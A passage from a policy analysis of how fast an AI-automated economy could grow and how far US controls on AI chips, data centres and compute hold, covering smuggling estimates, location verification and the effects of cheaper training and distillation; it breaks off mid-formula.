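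An economy with a single industry shows how this works. Suppose that every dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and power and wears out 10 cents of equipment. The other 40 cents can go into expansion. If a dollar of yearly output needs 80 cents of equipment, then g is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50% a year, and output doubles in about 17 months. (The numbers are invented.)

Today's economy can't grow like this because new factories would have no workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder's robots remove the shortage of workers. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

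The table shows how his results change as he adds complications. "Emergency hours" means running plants as hard as their owners could manage in a national emergency.

| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Today's operating hours, including the cost of robots and computing | About 15 months |
| Emergency hours | About 11 months |
| Emergency hours, costlier mining and construction delays | About 14 months |
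| The same, with a moderate share of output going to consumers | About 26 months |

Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. But in his technical figures, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years at today's operating hours. Growth at that pace would still be far faster than any large economy has grown.

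Construction delays matter less than the waits for chip factories and power lines might suggest, because builders can start new projects before they finish the old ones. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) explains this with a one-industry economy. If output could grow at a rate r without delays, and new capital takes L years to start working, the actual growth rate satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

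With r at 80% a year, output would double in 10 months if all new capital started working immediately, in 22 months if it took two years to start, and in 31 months if it took four.

Binder's figures for a fully automated economy leave out some of the longest waits. He assumes that AI removes all the time spent on regulation, and he excludes the backlogs for turbines and transformers because they reflect queues rather than the time needed to make the equipment. Both choices make sense for estimating how fast an economy could eventually grow, but they make the figures a poor guide to the first few years, when builders would still have to wait for equipment and permits.

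Part 3 also describes an economy that has redesigned its methods around robots. It drops offices and drivers' cabs, makes machines that wear out sooner, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less equipment. Its output could double in four to eight months.

Even with full automation, the United States could not grow rapidly right away, because it makes too few machine tools and too little metal. It would first have to expand those industries. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. It estimates that, with construction delays and plausible rates of saving, energy production would double four to five years after full automation, then double again in roughly half that time. Higher saving would barely shorten the first doubling, because there is a limit to how fast the factories that make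 machines can expand.

### Would some human tasks hold everything back?

Many economists expect much slower growth because of what they call weak links, the tasks that hold up everything else when they improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the logic of Amdahl's law to the whole economy. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, they calculate that output rises by a factor of

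(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, a low value. They assume cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy and find that infinitely productive AI would raise output by less than a fifth.

That result depends heavily on σ. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with an infinite speed-up, and output rises by half. When σ is 0.75, output more than triples.

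The calculation also holds the amount of work on the other tasks fixed, so it assumes that people replaced by AI don't move to those tasks. Binder assumes they do. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. For the same case, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only about a 3.6-fold increase.

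The truth probably lies between the two, since some people would change jobs but an accountant can't rewire a building without training. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring, dementia care and running kindergartens as work that people may go on doing for decades. Binder can fairly reply that steelworks don't need kindergartens to grow, but they do need electricians.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as automation spreads. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These results are preliminary. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks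 machines had taken over, a step they describe as heroic.

Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model spreads innovation evenly across all tasks. Real companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where they would make the most money. The model also has no stock of digital workers that companies can expand by buying more chips.

History partly supports the economists. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. American income per person still grew at around 2% a year, as it has since 1870. However, computers didn't take over whole jobs the way a general AI worker could, so this record is better evidence about partial automation than about full automation.

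The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Growth also becomes explosive in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines eventually do everything. Binder interprets the usual prediction of slow growth as a prediction that full automation won't happen, and accepts that this may be right. They mainly disagree about how soon AI and robots will be able to do the last essential tasks. That is a question about technology, and input-output tables and seventy years of economic data can't settle it.

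Most forecasters expect factories, laboratories and infrastructure to lag for a while. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual US economic growth, slightly above official forecasts. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham finds it odd that experts predicted only modest extra growth even in a scenario where AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

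Cunningham also doubts that slow adoption would help for long. Suppose the economy's potential output doubles every year, but businesses close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times its original level, and actual output has more than doubled. The argument works only if potential output doubles every year, which again requires nearly complete automation.

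### Would materials, rules or politics stop it?

Raw materials seem to be a weaker constraint. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so even large increases in mining costs would do little to slow the rest of the economy. Copper is one of the harder cases because miners have already used up much of the best ore. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would need over three times as much equipment for each tonne of copper, but aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

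Oil would run short sooner, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. Neither shortage would stop the growth, although a general table can omit a scarce material that a particular machine needs.

Governments could do more to slow it. Binder expects regulation to delay robot factories without stopping them, because a place that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. To stop robot factories, nearly every government would have to refuse to allow them, and keep refusing as the rewards grew. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also doubt that such coordination would last,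 but they count regulation among the credible reasons explosive growth might not happen. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Competition hasn't always overcome restrictions. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as working technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. But neither offered a country the chance to double its output every year, so the pressure to lift restrictions may be greater with AI.

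These doubts limit what the calculations can show. Vasco Grilo commented, when sharing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy warned that simplifications that are harmless in ordinary conditions may fail when economists stretch a model far beyond them. Binder's estimate is most useful as an answer to people who think the physical world can't grow quickly under any circumstances.

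### How long would physical chokepoints last?

A chokepoint can survive rapid growth. If the world made ten times as many advanced chips and ASML still built all the lithography machines for them, governments with influence over ASML would keep their leverage. They would lose much of it if another country built its own version of the machine, even if world output hardly changed. AI engineers could help it do so before robots had transformed anything else.

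This danger is hard to spot in input-output tables, which measure machines in dollars and group similar ones together. A lithography machine that only one company can make may therefore look like any other expensive equipment. When readers of Part 1 suggested that chip production would be the bottleneck, Binder replied that he was sceptical but that his categories might be too broad to show it. If chip production is the bottleneck, growth would be slower and control over chip making would be worth more.

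Some chokepoints would probably loosen before others. In the transition Binder describes from today's economy, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, while energy output takes years to double. Power supply may therefore limit growth for longer than the supply of ordinary machines.

Until AI can do nearly all cognitive work, new chip factories and power lines will probably still take years to build, except where money and urgency speed up construction. Once it can, governments would have perhaps four or five more years before the physical economy doubled, if Binder is right, and much less time after that. If Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation is right, they would have decades.

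Some dangers from AI could arrive quickly even if economic growth is slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its risks forward, since an attacker has to damage only one essential link. For example, a hacker could damage such a link in the financial system without needing any new factories.

For physical production, overseers can compare the doubling time with their own response time. If they take two years to act, a stock of robots that doubles every six years will grow to 1.3 times its size, and one that doubles every year will grow to four times its size. If the stock doubles every four to eight months, as in Binder's redesigned economy, it will grow to between 8 and 64 times its size. At that rate, inspectors who visited factories only after they opened would spend most of their time catching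 up with factories built since they wrote the rules, so they would need the power to approve or refuse a factory before it is built.

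## How firm a hold do chips and data centres give?

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which countries and companies can get advanced AI chips. Its main aim was to hold back China's armed forces and AI industry, not to make AI safer. But no government has tried harder to control AI through a physical product, so the results are the best available evidence of how much leverage chips provide.

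### From lithography machines to data centres

TSMC makes AI processors using ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine is about the size of a bus, and ASML ships a few dozen a year.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it in the same package and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that a count of finished chips doesn't show which component is limiting production.

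Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Nvidia's rivals are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity based on a chip Nvidia launched in 2022) in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. TSMC makes these chips too, so having more designers does little to weaken the hold that chip factories give.

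Ownership is becoming more concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Step | Main suppliers or owners | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | One company |
| Advanced chip making | TSMC | Large majority of the most advanced AI chips in 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all of the supply |
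| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Large majority of AI computing capacity |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 |

The steps offer different kinds of leverage. A ban on lithography machines is easy to enforce, because nobody can hide a bus-sized machine that needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, but it takes years to affect the supply of chips. A ban on chips can take effect within weeks, but smugglers can carry chips in a suitcase.

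The US government can restrict exports of Dutch and Taiwanese products partly because its rules cover many foreign goods made with American technology. It also relies on allied governments, which have adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Four years of changing rules

An export control requires a government licence before a good, technology or service reaches certain countries or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips. Officials can review applications case by case or apply a "presumption of denial", which means they will normally refuse.

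The October 2022 US rules restricted chips above certain performance levels. The US tightened them a year later and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the limits, and China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the US started requiring licences for them too. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

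In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The rule measured imports in total processing performance (TPP), a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Each capped country, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could have imported 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates to about 50,000 H100 chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

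The United States loosened its controls on chip sales to China in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

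The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that total shipments of the product to China won't exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must check its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

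After the change, a company in Shanghai could get a case-by-case review for H200s it planned to install in China, but its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company can train a model on rented chips in another country. Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could often use them this way in foreign data centres. The United States controlled the physical movement of chips, but using them remotely was generally legal, with some restrictions on uses and users.

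The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. The government filed it on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public comments on it. It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule covers data centres "wherever located" if they serve, on a significant scale, a customer that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. Anyone who knows that chips will go to such a data centre needs a licence to send them, and officials will review applications case by case. Press accounts have described the rule's scope differently. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*,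 places the affected data centres in the embargoed countries themselves and reports that companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to obtain licences.

Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer later also needs a licence, even though its chips arrived legally.

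Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, which is only about 760 H100s by Rhodium Group's conversion. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by dividing a large customer's work among several buildings.

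The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip ordered by certain foreign designers is not a restricted AI chip, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

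The rule still has several gaps. Computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, doesn't need a licence, although the same chips can train other models. The rule also depends on what sellers know about their customers. Because it controls exports, it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

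The industry reacted within weeks, so a chokepoint can work quickly once a government decides to use it. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders, and that banks suspended loans for related projects.

The decision took much longer, with eighteen months passing between the announcement that the AI Diffusion Rule would be rescinded and the publication of its replacement. Quarterly sales of AI computing power double about every nine months, so they would have roughly quadrupled in that time.

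### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up cases from indictments and news reports in which chips went missing or were allegedly redirected to China. These came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

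Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false or overstated allegations and for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment is more uncertain. If 200,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases actually reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at a 10% rate. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and uses a median of 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

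The second method starts with sellers inside China, where reselling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method for its resale estimate, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

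SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate. Nanos and colleagues write that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total ended up in China. The estimate is based partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, but the article also gives evidence from public trade records.

The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of this gap could be innocent. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

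Prices are better evidence. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. (Nanos and colleagues call this the price of a chip, but AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the unit must be a server or something larger.) Licensed H200s are an unlikely explanation, because the January rule relaxed controls only on exports from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for chips from other countries. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026.

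Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar pattern in earlier records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The estimates can be roughly compared by converting them to H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need about 10 gigawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 2.2 million. The hardware in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $11 billion would buy about 620,000.

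| Evidence | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Epoch AI's upper bound, to the end of 2025 | 1.6 million |
| Suspicious trade in 2026, at Supermicro prices | about 620,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts, by late 2026 | about 2.2 million |

Adding the 2026 trade to Epoch AI's median gives about 1.3 million, a little over half of SemiAnalysis's figure, and adding it to the upper bound gives 2.2 million. SemiAnalysis could be right, but the public evidence supports its figure only if smuggling before 2026 was near the top of Epoch AI's range. Trade records also leave out chips that smugglers label as something else, and Nanos and colleagues think the largest flow may be re-exports from the United States.

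A third estimate comes from C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. It searched six months of government records and concluded that its count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low. The estimates differ widely, but none supports the view that smuggling is trivial.

### What leaky controls still achieve

Even with smuggling, China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's customs-based figures show that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

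The smuggling estimate gives a similar share for China. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of world capacity and about a third of China's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. If smugglers had brought in 1.6 million H100-equivalents, China's share would be about 13%, and the United States would still have more than five times as much capacity.

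The controls don't explain the whole gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers wouldn't pay that if they could easily get enough legally.

National totals can also make the hold look firmer than it is. Epoch AI compares its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents with the entire stock of xAI, a leading American developer. If one Chinese company controlled all of them, it could train models on a similar scale. But they are probably spread across many owners, since some sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips. A few hundred chips would be too few to train a leading model but could run many copies of an existing one.

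The controls therefore work better for limiting how much AI a country can develop and use than for denying AI to a particular group. A government worried about a rival's whole industry can tolerate some leakage, but if it is worried about one laboratory's dangerous project, a single successful shipment could defeat the controls.

### Checking where chips go and who uses them

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, groups the possible checks by whether they show where the chips are, who has them, or what they are doing. She considers methods that could be ready in about a year.

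Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips, but this takes a lot of staff. A video tour costs less, though the operator could stage it or use AI to fake the pictures. The most scalable method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

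greatest possible distance in km = 100 × response time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds must be within about 300 km of the server. From Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, an answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip appear farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, because otherwise another machine near the server could answer for it.

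This would have made it harder to hide the kind of gap that Nvidia found at Megaspeed. But a chip can't respond to a location check while it is switched off in a warehouse or a shipping container, so a smuggler might have weeks before the missing response looked suspicious. An accurate location also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely. A company in Beijing could train a model on a chip that is exactly where its export licence requires.

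That requires checking the users. Exporters can search company records for hidden Chinese owners before they sell, and Avellar suggests cloud companies could do similar checks if the rules covered them. The November rule now does so for large customers. The checks are most useful before a sale. They can't show whether the buyer later resells the chips or lets someone else use them.

The law has not kept up with the use of subsidiaries and shell companies. In September 2025 the government extended some controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, then suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Overseas subsidiaries of companies based in China have needed licences for advanced chips since November 2023, but the agency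 still saw a need to clarify this in guidance issued in May 2026.

How a customer will use the chips is the hardest thing to check. An exporter can compare the customer's stated purpose with its known business, which might expose a furniture company that orders thousands of AI chips. This comparison wouldn't help much with an online retailer that really does run a recommender system and also wants to train a language model.

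The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law and make exporters report suspected diversion. In 2026, lawmakers were still urging Congress to pass it. The Bureau of Industry and Security can make location verification a condition of an export licence without the bill.

However, the agency has few people to follow up on the results of the checks. Avellar describes it as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and doubts that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. She suggests accrediting private auditors, which would add capacity, but a location alert only helps if an investigator acts on it before the chips disappear into another company's data centre.

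### What data centres reveal, and whether power is a chokepoint

Large data centres are hard to hide, partly because infrared cameras can detect their heat. Outsiders can also estimate the computing capacity of some of them. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

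Smaller sites are much harder to spot. At the conversion rate above, the 760 H100s at the threshold of the November rule would use about half a megawatt, roughly as much as 400 American homes. Such a building might never stand out in satellite images, and an electricity company would have little reason to suspect it.

Power use also does not reveal what the computers are doing. Ansari notes that a climate simulation can look much like AI training from outside, and found no published study of how often power monitoring would give false alarms. Cloud companies can see more because they have records of power, network traffic and chip activity. Software using these records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Neither kind of monitoring would show whether the model being trained was a harmless translator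 or a hacking tool.

Power and permits still have some properties of a chokepoint. Officials can measure a site's power demand, the local utility can refuse to connect it, and the local planning authority can refuse to approve it. Long waits for grid connections also give governments years of notice of the largest projects, unless the developer brings its own generators, as xAI did in Memphis. A government could use those years to make approval conditional on access for inspectors, secure storage for models or reports on large training runs.

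Data centres are harder to control than advanced chips because thousands of utilities and authorities around the world decide on their power and permits, whereas only one company makes the lithography machines those chips require. When a county refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it in another county or country. Permits give a government a fairly strong hold on data centres in its own territory, if it is willing to lose some of them, but almost no hold on a foreign rival's.

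Concentrated ownership may be more useful. American regulators could reach most of the world's AI computing capacity through five companies that already record their customers' use in detail for billing. Ansari rates such records as usable now, but they don't cover chips that companies run for themselves, and a customer can split its work among several providers.

### China's own chips

The most serious long-term threat to the hold is that China will make enough good chips for itself. It has already begun to replace imports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of China's AI computing capacity, excluding smuggled and rented chips.

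Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese production. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could produce tens of millions of them a year.

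The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis counts processors and Epoch AI counts finished chips with memory. Extra processors are little use without enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte by then, because SMIC can't match TSMC's most advanced manufacturing. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives a gap of about 100 to 1, which is where the 1% comes from.

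Smuggled memory would help Huawei, but not enough for it to catch up with Nvidia. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

US export decisions could change the balance of computing power faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 performs about as many calculations a second as an H100, so three million would be more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. The January rule would allow that many exports only if American customers had received at least six million H200s, but even a fraction of that three million would matter more than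 most smuggling cases.

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips and reduce Huawei's income. The argument has some merit, since a government can't threaten to withhold a product that its rival no longer buys. But China restricted imports of the H20 even when Washington was willing to allow its sale, which suggests that the Chinese government wants a domestic industry whether or not American chips are available. If so, sales would add to China's computing power without doing much to preserve American leverage.

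Chinese-made memory could weaken American leverage sooner than Chinese-made lithography machines. Chinese companies still have no commercial equivalent of ASML's most advanced machines, but they are already expanding memory production, and Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage in memory will shrink by 85% in two years. Controls on memory-making equipment may therefore do more to preserve American leverage over the next few years than further limits on finished chips.

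## Does that hold last when models get cheaper to train and easy to copy?

Control over chips limits what a developer can build only while capable models need a lot of computing. Developers keep reducing that need by improving their algorithms and data, letting finished models compute for longer on hard problems, and training new models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone else can use the model without training it.

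### Better algorithms

Suppose a model of a certain ability takes C₀ operations to train today, and developers learn to train an equally good one with g times less computing each year. After t years they need

C = C₀ / g^t

Researchers have often put g at about 3. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years from now.

The best current estimate of g is higher. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts it at around 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. His estimate includes gains from better training data, which may matter more than better algorithms.

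The table converts these rates into numbers of chips, assuming that training lasts 90 days and that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

| g | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| (today) | 10^26 | about 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | about 4,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 1,200 |
| 10 | 10^23 | about 32 |
| 50 | 8 × 10^20 | one, for about three weeks |

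A Chinese customer just below the 760-H100 threshold of the November 2026 rule could train today's 10^26 model in about three and a half years if g is 3, and in about 20 months if g is 10.

Nobody knows g well, mainly because developers rarely publish how much computing they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that matched earlier ones with less computing. It finds savings of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median near 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its estimate of 60 by giving some ability levels more weight than others. Ho admits that his own answer might change from day to day.

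The formula also assumes that small developers save as much as large ones, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. As Ho summarises the results, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending that trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though this figure is shaky because the experiments stopped at 10^18. If savings are smaller at small scales, someone with 32 chips will have to wait longer than the table suggests.

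### More computing at the time of use

A trained model often gives better answers when it can use more computing on each request, such as by reasoning through a problem at length. Rules based on the number of training operations don't count this extra computing. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari lists extra computing at the time of use, along with distillation, among the loopholes in such thresholds, because a developer can stay below the threshold in training and make up the difference in capability later.

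This weakens the threshold more than it weakens control over chips, since the extra computing and running many agents both require chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

However, each chip can now run more agents. The same page reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. A chip shortage can therefore stop an actor from running a million of the best agents, but it does little to stop anyone from running a few agents that would have been among the best a year or two ago.

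### Training on another model's outputs

To distil a model, a developer sends it many requests, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it learned from, and needed only 3% of the computing used to train BERT.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) examines whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. One example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, so a very small model loses much of the performance. The data needed for distillation are easy to get. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

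Ho guesses that distillation makes it several times cheaper to train a model with a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times cheaper. Distilled models tend to do better on popular tests than on other work, and developers still need their own trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning. A company that relies on distillation also has to wait for someone else to build the better model. The leading companies could keep their best models to themselves or turn away suspicious customers, but these measures control digital access rather than chips.

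### Open-weight release

People who download an open-weight model may still need a lot of hardware to run it. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s.

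That is too much for most hobbyists, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent it, and a government that looks for clusters of thousands of chips would not notice a cluster of 35. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year.

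### Why the largest owners of chips still gain

Falling costs help the leaders too. If a new method lets everyone do ten times as much with each chip, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps its tenfold advantage. It can use the savings to train a better model, while the rival uses them to catch up with the leader's model from last year.

A simple calculation shows how much time such an advantage is worth. Let k be the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, and c the factor by which both grow each year. If both use equally good methods, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

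lag in years = ln k / ln(g × c)

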